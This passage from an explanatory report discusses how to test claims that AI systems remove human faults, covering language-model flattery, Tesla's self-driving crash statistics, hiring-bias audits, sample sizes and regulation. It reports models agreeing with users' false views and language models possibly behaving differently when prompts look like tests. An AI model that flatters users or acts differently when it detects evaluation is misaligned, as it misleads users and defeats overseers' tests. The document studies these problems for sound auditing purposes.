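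They have not tested this smallest penalty in training. It would need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when a model agrees only by leaving something out. It also reduces flattery only to its level before preference training, which was already high in the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

### Flattery in current models

Developers have had several years to apply these remedies. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no tendency for newer models to flatter more. This offers some reassurance that commercial pressure is not making flattery worse, but it does not show that flattery has fallen. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4 mini, without special instructions, still agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on questions about language technology. Telling it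 to put accuracy first reduced this to 54.8%, so much of the flattery was avoidable without new training.

Some flattery also depends on the information an assistant has about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question in tests of 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. A developer who measures flattery only in conversations without user information will therefore underestimate it in an assistant that stores such information.

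## How to test whether a human fault has been removed

A developer who says that a system lacks a human fault is making a claim that others can check. The check has five steps:

1. Name the fault as something a tester can count.
2. Measure how often people show it in the conditions the system will face.
3. Measure how often the system shows it in those conditions.
4. Measure how often it occurs when people and the system work together.
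5. Repeat the measurements after updates.

A test that skips a step can still produce an impressive number, as Tesla's crash statistics did.

### Naming the fault

The test needs a measurable definition of the fault, because "human error" and "bias" are too vague to count. For speeding, a tester could measure the share of driving time spent more than 5 km/h above the posted limit. For hiring, the tester could compare interview rates for résumés that differ only in the name, and treat a gap of 2 percentage points as a failure. It is best to choose the definition before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the one that gives the best score.

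A weaker test uses an overall figure, such as crashes per mile, which can hide the fault. Workers who label Tesla's training videos told Reuters that clips of Full Self-Driving (FSD) regularly showed speeding, which engineers treated as a low priority. One worker had seen a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Most such trips end without a crash, so they lower the number of crashes per mile.

In hiring, a test that checks only final decisions can miss a fault at an earlier stage, such as a slanted résumé summary. To look for slanted summaries, *Bias in the Tails* generated nearly a million summaries from 1,073 invented résumés. Vendors' definitions of fairness also need checking. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a survey of audit methods, cites research showing that vendors' claims to have reduced bias often don't match any technically defensible definition.

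### Measuring people under the same conditions

Without a human baseline, a tester can't tell whether a system has removed a fault, copied it or made it worse. A mismatched baseline can be worse than none, because it attaches an exact number to a misleading claim.

In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind such claims, and published their criticisms in May 2026. The main problems were these:

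| What Tesla did | A fairer comparison |
|---|---|
| Set its own airbag crashes against American crashes that needed a tow truck | Count airbag crashes on both sides |
| Compared Teslas, on average 4.1 years old, with a national fleet averaging 12.8 years | Use cars of similar age and equipment |
| Counted a crash only if the system was on at some point in the last 5 seconds | Also count crashes within 30 seconds, the US regulator's reporting window |
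| Used the miles on which drivers chose to switch the system on | Match roads, traffic and weather |

Many crashes that need a tow truck are too mild to set off an airbag, so the first mismatch made other drivers look much worse. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former statistician at the US road-safety regulator, repeated the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. This correction alone cut the tenfold advantage to about threefold. Benedetti added that FSD is not necessarily three times safer, because the other flaws remain.

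Tesla argues on its safety page that the crashes in the tow-truck data come closest in severity to its own "major collisions". But Reuters points out that the same federal data included airbag crashes. Tesla also says the most direct comparison is with its own cars when people drive them by hand. That is a better baseline, and Tesla's figures for it show how much the other problems matter.

Newer Teslas had less than half as many major collisions per mile as older ones in North America in 2025, even when people drove both by hand. According to the dossier that Tesla prepared for European regulators, the rate was 1.18 per million miles in older cars without active safety features such as automatic braking, and 0.51 in cars with them. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) compared highway driving in newer Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on and off. The cars went 8.9 million miles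 between major collisions with FSD and 5 million without it, an advantage of 1.8 times. Tesla was advertising an advantage of seven times at that point, and by November 2026 it was claiming nine, according to the investment newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*.

The 5-second window can distort even a comparison within Tesla's fleet. Suppose FSD drifts towards oncoming traffic, the driver switches it off, and the car crashes eight seconds later. Tesla would count this as a manual-driving crash, which lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the manual rate it is compared with. A 30-second window has the opposite problem, since it also includes crashes that drivers cause after taking over. Reporting results for both windows would show how much the comparison depends on that choice.

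Drivers also use FSD more on the roads where everyone crashes less:

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

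From January to October 2025, newer Teslas using FSD in North America had 382 major collisions. At the overall rate for newer Teslas driven manually, they would have had about 969, which makes FSD look 2.5 times safer. At the manual rate for each kind of road, they would have had about 753, which lowers the advantage to 2.0 times.

Drivers' choices may also explain some of the remaining advantage. Tesla acknowledges in the dossier that its fleet studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these could influence when drivers use FSD. It says to treat the results as observational associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Tesla's tests on fixed city routes partly address the problem by separating results by weather and time of day, but Tesla says those routes don't represent normal driving. The public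 claim of ten times safer included none of these caveats. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla also gave its self-published safety figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

Tesla could run the missing experiment by offering FSD to willing owners only on randomly chosen days, then comparing all their driving on those days with all their driving on the others. Drivers could still leave the system off in heavy rain, but the comparison would include rainy miles from both sets of days.

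Outsiders have little chance of correcting the figures. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), he and Senator Blumenthal complain that the regulator doesn't require manufacturers to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can turn its crash reports into rates. They also point out that Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications. This probably distorts comparisons between Tesla's own cars less than comparisons with the national figures, because Tesla would also miss such crashes in manual driving, while the police records behind the national figures include them.

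Waymo's benchmark avoids most of these problems because it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers on the same kinds of crashes and roads, in the same areas, and because the cars have no driver to switch the system off.

### How many miles are enough

A fair comparison can still be too small. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless car had the same rate, the chance of a death in any one mile would be 0.0000000109. The chance of *n* miles without a death would be:

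(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ

If a fleet's true rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 275 million. A fleet that drives this far without a death therefore gives 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than 1.09. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the same confidence requires about 435 million miles, and if two occur, about 578 million.

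The mileage depends heavily on the event being counted and on how precise the answer must be:

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than people's, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

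The last row assumes that the cars really are 20% better and gives the test an 80% chance of detecting it.

A clean record over a short distance can mean little, as Tesla's European tests show. By the time of the dossier, Tesla's test cars had driven about 1 million miles in Europe using FSD, with no collisions that Tesla attributed to the system. By the same formula, this shows only that the rate of such collisions is probably below 3 per million miles. People driving newer Teslas by hand on European highways have about 0.5 minor collisions per million miles, so FSD's rate could still be several times higher.

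Critics have found problems with RAND's calculation, though most don't change its conclusion. Driverless Future objects that it counts deaths instead of fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes would raise the required 275 million miles by about 9%. The death rate for human drivers also changes. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and about 1.20 in 2024, and using the 2024 rate would lower the requirement to about 250 million miles.

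*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes a stronger objection, that such models rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The figures in the billions depend on the bell curve, but the 275 million figure doesn't. The inaccuracy hardly matters for a car only 20% safer than people, since a test of billions of miles would include many deaths. But for a car 80% safer, RAND's formula gives about 177 million miles, which is too low because even a test with no deaths needs 275 million.

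In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said that later work had explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that aerospace researchers had done similar work almost 25 years before the RAND paper.

Testing for a specific fault usually takes much less driving than testing for deaths, because the fault is more common. Suppose people illegally pass 1% of stopped school buses. If a driverless fleet meets 298 stopped buses and illegally passes none, we can be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than 1%. This tests whether the fault has been removed, though it doesn't directly measure deaths.

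### How many applications are enough

Audits of hiring software face the same problem with small differences. Suppose the software passes 25% of applicants from one group and 23% of equally qualified applicants from another, about the gap that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. A common rule of thumb for the sample size is:

applications per group = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

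Here *p* is the average pass rate, 0.24, and *d* is the gap, 0.02, so the audit needs roughly 7,300 applications per group. With the factor of 16, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none.

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times the sample, or about 29,000 people per group. An audit with 500 per group can reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more. Even if such an audit finds "no significant difference", the software could still be treating thousands of people unfairly. *Bias in the Tails* warns that audits of language models typically use samples too small to detect subtle effects.

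### Changing one detail

Paired tests can detect a small gap with far fewer cases. The two résumés in a pair differ only in the name, so differences in qualifications cancel out. Only the pairs that get different answers carry information about bias:

pairs needed = 8 × share of pairs with different answers ÷ *d*²

When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, it gave different answers for about 6% of pairs. At that rate, an audit needs only 1,200 pairs to detect a gap of 2 percentage points. Their test used 24,024 pairs per model, built from 6,007 real job advertisements, enough to detect a gap of about half a point.

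Researchers first used this method on human employers. In a 2004 American experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than applicants with African American names and identical résumés, according to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). Software is easier to test because researchers can give it the same résumé thousands of times, provided each test starts afresh, whereas an employer might become suspicious of the repetition.

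The changed detail may carry more information than the tester intends. A name can suggest age or social class as well as race, and Wilson and Caliskan found that some models' results also depend on how common a name is. Using many names for each group, matched for how common they are, reduces this problem.

A model's answer can also depend on features of the test that have nothing to do with the applicant. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models are sensitive to the wording and format of a prompt and, when they compare two candidates, to the order in which the candidates appear. It cites a 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects it was meant to measure. Vohra and Ravikiran registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked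 the analysis to suit the result.

Testers can reverse the order of each pair and try several wordings. They can also include control pairs, such as two résumés with different white names. If the software treats the résumés in these pairs differently as often as it does in pairs with one white name and one Black name, race is a poor explanation for the difference.

Even the results of careful paired tests may not apply beyond the cases tested. *Can AI Judge You?* reviews research on Indian applicants, including one study that found models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often. Another study changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect. Both could be right, because a résumé and an interview transcript give a model very different amounts of information besides the name.

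Artificial résumés may also lack the gaps, odd job titles and spelling mistakes that influence decisions about real people. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* instead used real résumés to compare several language models with a hiring model already in use. It measured bias with methods based on adverse-impact analysis, which compares groups' selection rates. Real résumés reflect the mix of applicants an employer gets, but a gap between groups may reflect differences in their qualifications. A common American guideline treats it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Pass rates of 23% and 25% give a ratio of 92%, so the gap in the earlier example would not trigger a warning. Paired tests and real records have different weaknesses, so an auditor should use both.

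### Tests that a system can recognise

A language model may behave differently if the prompt looks like a test. A short prompt with an obviously Black name, a résumé and a warning not to discriminate could easily reveal its purpose. This might explain why adding realistic details about the employer widened the racial gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured, but the details could also have affected the models in other ways. Either way, the simple prompts were misleading about how the models would behave at work.

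An auditor can make a test harder for the system to recognize by hiding the test résumés among real applications, submitting the two résumés in each pair at different times, and using the employer's actual prompt and settings. The auditor can also compare results from tests that look artificial with results from tests that don't. A large difference suggests that the artificial-looking tests are unreliable, even if the cause of the difference is unknown.

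A developer that knows about a test in advance can prepare the system for it, even if the system can't recognise the test. Two former employees told Reuters that before Tesla unveiled its Cybercab in October 2024, staff drove the event's route every night for weeks, and labellers spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and road markings in the videos. A successful drive on that route shows very little about how the car would perform on roads that staff have not prepared it for. Tesla says it did not train FSD on the fixed routes in its European dossier, which makes those results more useful. An outside tester could choose the routes and keep them secret until the day of the test.

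### Finding out where the fault came from

Testing a system for a fault shows whether it has the fault, but not whether it learned the fault from people. Finding that out requires access to the training data, and preferably the ability to retrain the system.

The simplest test of the training data is to have independent experts judge a random sample of records again, then compare the original labels with the new ones for each group. A random sample can catch mistakes the model has already copied, which the review of KATE's triage records tended to miss. For FSD, a tester could take clips that Tesla's labellers marked as good driving and measure how often the car exceeded the speed limit. This would show whether the examples contain speeding, but not whether the network learned it from them.

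Developers can get stronger evidence by retraining the system with the same cases, inputs and training method, changing only the labels or the target. If the fault shrinks, the original labels or target were at least partly responsible, as they were when Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict illnesses instead of medical costs. Training each version several times from different random starting points shows whether the change is larger than the variation between runs.

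If the fault doesn't shrink, the result is harder to interpret, because the new target may contain the same bias, or the fault may come from the system's design or an earlier stage of training. Selective labels can also obscure the result. Retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much for most researchers, so they usually change a later stage of training or use smaller models instead.

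### Testing people and the system together

A system that does well alone may do badly when a person uses it, or the reverse. In Vicente and Matute's simulated medical task, faulty advice made people less accurate. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary assistant improved people's decisions even though it favoured their opinions. Testing either AI alone would have missed these effects.

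Tesla's crash statistics have a related problem. Reuters points out that a person supervises FSD at all times, so the statistics compare drivers who have FSD with drivers who don't. Former employees described clips in which drivers took over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on a crossing. If the driver prevents the crash, those miles count as safe driving with FSD. The figures may be relevant to someone deciding whether to use FSD with supervision, but they can't show how safe it would be without a driver.

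The opposite risk is that drivers stop paying attention. Tesla tested for this in Europe by recording where drivers looked in the five seconds before a lane change. Before changes to the right, 91.8% of those using FSD made at least one relevant check, compared with 81.4% of those driving by hand. But the drivers were Tesla's trained staff, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a check. Tesla says drives with untrained people gave consistent results. It also recorded about a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD as without it on American highways, though drivers again chose when to use the system.

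A better design assigns people at random to work with or without the system, and also tests the system alone where that is safe. Comparing the three results shows whether people correct the system's mistakes or adopt them. The test should use the people who will do the job, with their usual workload, since a nurse with one patient has more time to question a recommendation than a nurse with a full waiting room. Testing them again without the system is also useful, because they may keep making some of its errors, as Vicente and Matute's participants did.

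### Repeating the test after updates

A test result applies only to the software version tested. Former Tesla workers told Reuters that each FSD update improved some driving behaviours and made others worse. Screens in their office showed the average distance between driver interventions, which one worker said went "up and down like the stock market". Waymo's school-bus violations began after an update.

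The change after an update can be hard to measure when collisions are rare. Tesla reports that FSD's rate of major collisions on urban collector roads fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate on highways rose by 17%, but there were only 29 major highway collisions in 2024, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Changes in how people use a system can also look like changes in the system. According to Motorhead, the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 crash rates for each kind of road, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 7%. A tester should therefore compare versions on the same kinds of road.

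A company can't wait for its cars to drive another 275 million miles after every update, so the tests it repeats have to concentrate on common faults. It can run a few thousand paired résumés through a new version in hours, or send a new driving system past several hundred parked school buses on a closed track. It should keep some cases secret from the developers so that they can't train the system on them, and add a new case whenever the system fails in ordinary use. Tests with people take longer, and are most important to repeat when an update changes what users see or how much the system does without asking.

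## Whether the promise should require proof before deployment

Several laws now regulate what companies say about their AI systems, how they test them, or when they can use them. As of December 2026, none of the four laws in this table requires a developer to measure how often people show a fault and then demonstrate that its system does better.

| Rule | Does it test the specific fault? | Does it require a human baseline? | When does it apply? |
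|---|---|---|---|
| US advertising law | Only if the seller claims to have removed it | Only if the claim compares the product with people | Before the seller makes the claim |
| New York City's hiring-audit law | Partly, through selection rates by sex and race | No | Before use, then every year |
| Britain's draft principles for self-driving vehicles | Yes, for speeding and other traffic offences | A standard of good driving, but no measured rate | Before authorisation, with yearly monitoring afterwards |
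| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Bias in general | No | Before sale, from December 2027 at the earliest |

### Advertising claims in the United States

American advertising law controls what a company says about a product, not whether the company can sell it. The Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they publish it, so a company needs evidence that its software is unbiased before advertising it that way.

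The FTC applied this rule to IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. In December 2024, it alleged that the company had no evidence for its claim that the software had zero gender or racial bias. IntelliVision had also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that the software was not among the hundred best algorithms in government tests.

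In January 2025, the FTC voted 5-0 to approve the final order, which bars IntelliVision from calling its software accurate or unbiased without "competent and reliable testing". According to the FTC's analysis, that testing must support the claim when the company makes it. The order binds the company for 20 years (Faegre Drinker, *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*).

Whether IntelliVision needs a human baseline depends on what it claims. It would have to test only its software to claim equal accuracy for men and women, but it would also have to test security guards to claim that the software misidentifies fewer women than they do. The order would not require a bias test if the company made no claim about bias.

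The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict AI companies. In December 2025, it cancelled an order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, saying the order "unduly burdens" innovation. This was the first result of a White House plan to have the agency review all its past orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC objected to condemning a tool merely because someone could misuse it. That reasoning doesn't apply to IntelliVision, whose own claims were the problem, but the review could still discourage new cases.

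### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year and publish a summary. They must also tell applicants that they use such a tool. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares the groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

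The law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although it may then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The ratio also can't show whether the tool is better or worse than the recruiters it replaced. A tool that selects 20% of men and 16% of women has an impact ratio of 0.80. It narrows the gap at a company whose recruiters used to select 20% of men and 12% of women, but widens it at one whose recruiters selected 20% and 19%. Both companies would publish the same ratio of 0.80. The ratio also isn't adjusted for qualifications, so a tool that marks women down could still score 1.0 if the women who applied were better qualified than the men.

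The city has enforced the law weakly. The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

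Many employers may not have commissioned an audit. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and these covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry report in which more than 98% of those companies used hiring software. Some of that gap is legitimate, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule people. But employers have broad discretion to decide whether they meet that definition, and many don't record applicants' race and sex, as PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* notes.

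Enforcement may soon improve. The agency has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Illinois has taken a different approach. Its amended Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, requires notice to applicants and prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Such a ban targets the harm directly, but someone usually has to detect the discrimination after it has happened.

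### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to requiring proof before deployment. The government must authorise a self-driving vehicle before it can use public roads without a person monitoring it. The standard is that the vehicle be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles for applying that standard. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

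This standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It also describes how people should drive, so it can catch faults that most drivers share. Tesla's Study 8 compared its cars with the surrounding traffic, so the cars could pass the comparison while speeding. The first British principle says that vehicles should comply with speed limits, whatever other drivers do. The standard does not apply to a supervised system such as Tesla's, because a person is still monitoring the road.

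The tenth principle addresses copying more directly. When anyone judges a vehicle's safety by comparing it with people or using data from them, those people should be representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This would rule out ordinary traffic as a benchmark for speeding. But the principle is about judging safety, and its wording may not cover the footage a developer uses for training.

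The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Trials in Britain are too small to give statistically significant results, crash risk varies between roads, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Examiners would instead look at how the vehicle behaves. The Dutch authority RDW is considering a fairly concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

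A vehicle's behaviour can be tested more quickly than its crash rate, and such tests work well for specific faults such as speeding. But good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. The Act therefore also aims to improve road safety overall, and the government must publish a yearly report on how the authorised vehicles have performed.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU AI Act classes software for hiring, credit and some other important decisions as high-risk. Developers of this software will have to meet requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. They will have to check training data for bias, but they won't have to compare the system with the people who did the job before.

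The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope reports that they will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Danish Standards, explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards they need before the duties start.

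The same amendment may help developers find bias sooner. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Without information on people's race or disability, a developer can't easily check whether a system treats racial groups or disabled people differently.

### Who should have to show what

The simplest argument for prior proof is that a company that relies on a benefit should be able to demonstrate it. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues objected that debates about AI often assume that products work as advertised. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan made a related argument about software that makes decisions about people by predicting their future. They argued that such software often fails by its own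 standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, partly because what it predicts differs from what the decision-maker cares about, as with the spending score.

Developers are also usually the only ones who can produce the evidence. Mobley can't retrain Workday's software, and Swedish officials can't retrain Tesla's network. If outsiders had to prove that a fault remained, most faults would go unproved.

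The best objection to requiring proof before deployment is that it puts a burden on AI systems that nobody puts on people. Employers don't have to show that recruiters are unprejudiced before letting them reject applicants, and Kline and colleagues found that large companies discriminate. Requiring proof only of AI systems protects whatever faults the existing hiring process has.

That reply is a good answer to a demand for perfection, but a much weaker one to a demand that the company support its own promise. A developer that says its software will remove recruiters' prejudice has already compared the software with people, so the proof should address that comparison. An audit of a few thousand paired résumés takes only hours, so a company that has not run one can't plausibly blame the expense.

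### One fault in many places

A copied fault can do more damage than the same fault in a person because many organisations use the same software. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of unfairly rejecting an applicant, and they decide independently. The chance that all ten reject the applicant is:

0.3¹⁰ = about 6 in a million

If all ten use the same program, and it has a 30% chance of unfairly rejecting that applicant, the chance that all ten do so is also 30%. The average number of unfair rejections is three in both cases, but the shared program leaves some applicants rejected by all ten. Real recruiters share prejudices, so their decisions are not independent and the true difference is smaller.

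One argument against requiring proof is that a developer can correct a shared fault everywhere at once, whereas retraining thousands of recruiters takes years and may not work. But the software repeats the fault in every decision until someone notices it, and a quick correction helps only if it works and someone checks. Waymo's school-bus violations continued after its update.

### How a promise weakens oversight

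People may stop looking for a fault once they are told it has been removed. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants deferred to other people's answers much more often when the researchers labelled those answers as an AI's. A manager who believes that software is objective may likewise remove the checks that would expose its errors.

Requiring proof could increase overreliance, since a nurse may trust a certified system even more than an advertised one. A certificate that covers only one fault could also give the impression that the system has no others. Regulators can reduce that risk by stating exactly what the developer tested. A label that reads "under-triage of critically ill adults: 8%, compared with 12% for nurses in the same departments" gives a nurse more reason to stay alert than one that reads "clinically validated".

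### What waiting costs

The strongest case against requiring proof before deployment comes from research on road deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars on the roads when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in most of the hundreds of scenarios they ran, which varied the rates of adoption and improvement. The margin was sometimes very large, even though the cars still had some crashes that safer cars would have avoided.

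Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, and self-driving cars that are 10% safer could take over all the driving now. Each year of waiting would mean 100 more deaths. If the cars would be 90% safer after five years whether or not regulators allowed them on the roads earlier, waiting until then would mean 500 more deaths without making the cars any safer.

But this assumes that regulators know the cars are 10% safer. If the cars might instead be 20% more dangerous, letting them take over could cost 200 lives a year. On average, it saves lives only if:

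chance that the cars are safer > deaths added if worse ÷ (deaths added if worse + deaths avoided if better)

Here that is 200 ÷ 300, or 67%. Whether early deployment saves lives therefore depends on evidence about the cars, and evidence of a 10% difference in deaths takes a very long time to collect, as RAND's mileage calculation shows. A large advantage shows up much sooner, so the wait for proof is shortest for the cars that would save the most lives. Waymo's advantage in serious crashes, for example, is already clear.

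High standards may also speed up adoption. The Department for Transport cites a survey that found making self-driving vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. The department still decided against requiring this, partly because it expects a higher standard to delay the vehicles and their benefits.

Companies sometimes overstate the harm of waiting. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, cites 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States among people who don't take their medicine as prescribed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But people miss their medicine for many reasons, including side effects and forgetfulness, and faster renewals address only some of them, so a year's delay would cause far fewer than 125,000 deaths.

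The argument is weak when testing is quick. If a company can check its hiring software in an afternoon, applicants lose almost nothing by waiting for the result.

### Evidence that exists only after deployment

Some faults cannot be measured properly until people use the system. Drivers may become less attentive over months, nurses may start to overrule the software for certain patients, and rare accidents can only be measured across a large fleet. A rule that required all proof before deployment would keep such systems off the market forever.

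However, developers can get more of this evidence before deployment than the objection suggests. A hospital can run triage software and record its recommendations without showing them to nurses, then compare the recommendations and the nurses' own decisions with what happened to the patients. This tests the software's recommendations before they affect anyone, but not how nurses would respond to them.

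In hiring, a company could do the equivalent by starting as Cowgill's experiment did, letting the software add interviews but not take them away, and requiring good results before letting it reject people. The company would still have no results for applicants whom both the recruiters and the software turned down, so it would have to interview a few of them at random.

### Inspecting software and inspecting people

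Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A recruiter may not know why an applicant seemed unsuitable, or may lie about the reason. With software, an investigator can examine the training data and the outcome the software was trained to predict, and test how changing one detail of an application affects the result.

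Mullainathan took the argument further in a 2019 newspaper column. He had worked on both the 2004 experiment with invented résumés and the study of the spending score. The résumé experiment took months to show that employers discriminated, and it offered no obvious way to change them. The researchers studying the score traced its bias to the data and could build a less biased version. On this view, replacing a prejudiced person with a biased program can be progress, because the program is easier to fix.

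The argument depends on the kind of access that Obermeyer and colleagues had and outside auditors rarely get. Kleinberg and colleagues said that the benefits require rules on keeping and disclosing records. Knowing how to repair a fault doesn't mean that anyone will, as Obermeyer's testimony to the US Senate made clear.

If software is easier to inspect, its developer can inspect it before selling it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a good reason to prefer software that its developer has inspected, but their point doesn't justify letting the developer skip the inspection.

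### A system that keeps the fault but does less harm

A system can keep a human fault it was meant to remove and still be better than the people it replaces. Suppose drivers in a city have 100 serious crashes a year, 30 because of speeding and 70 for other reasons. A driverless system speeds as much as people do, so the 30 remain, but it cuts the other 70 to 20. Banning it for speeding would result in 50 more serious crashes a year than allowing it.

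Banning the system would be a mistake if the only alternative were to release it unchanged, but the developer could usually reduce the speeding instead. If a cap on the car's speed would prevent 25 of the 30 crashes, releasing the system without the cap would lead to 25 more crashes a year than releasing it with the cap. Tesla's reduced speed margin in Europe suggests that such changes can be easy. A regulator should therefore compare a system with the best version its developer could reasonably build, as well as with people.

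Unequal treatment is harder to weigh, because the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. The program at St George's was consistent, but that did not help the women it kept from getting an interview. In the invented moderation example, wrongful removals fell overall but rose for posts in African American English. Both systems would be approved if they were judged only on their total number of errors.

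Under the draft British principles, vehicles should improve safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users. That seems a sensible condition for other systems too. A fall in total harm can justify keeping a fault for a while if no group ends up worse off than it was when people did the work, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the fault is gone.

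### Approval in stages

Regulators can also let a system start small and expand as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company in return for safeguards.

In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review each decision afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should be mild and reversible.

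Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company lasts 12 months from launch. Under it, the company's terms of service may not exclude liability for medical harm caused by the AI's output. The company's advertising also may not imply that the state endorses the product, which limits the risk that official approval makes patients too trusting.

How much can the two thresholds prove? If doctors find no serious errors among *n* patients, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*:

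| Patients without a serious error | Error rate is probably below | Chance of missing an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

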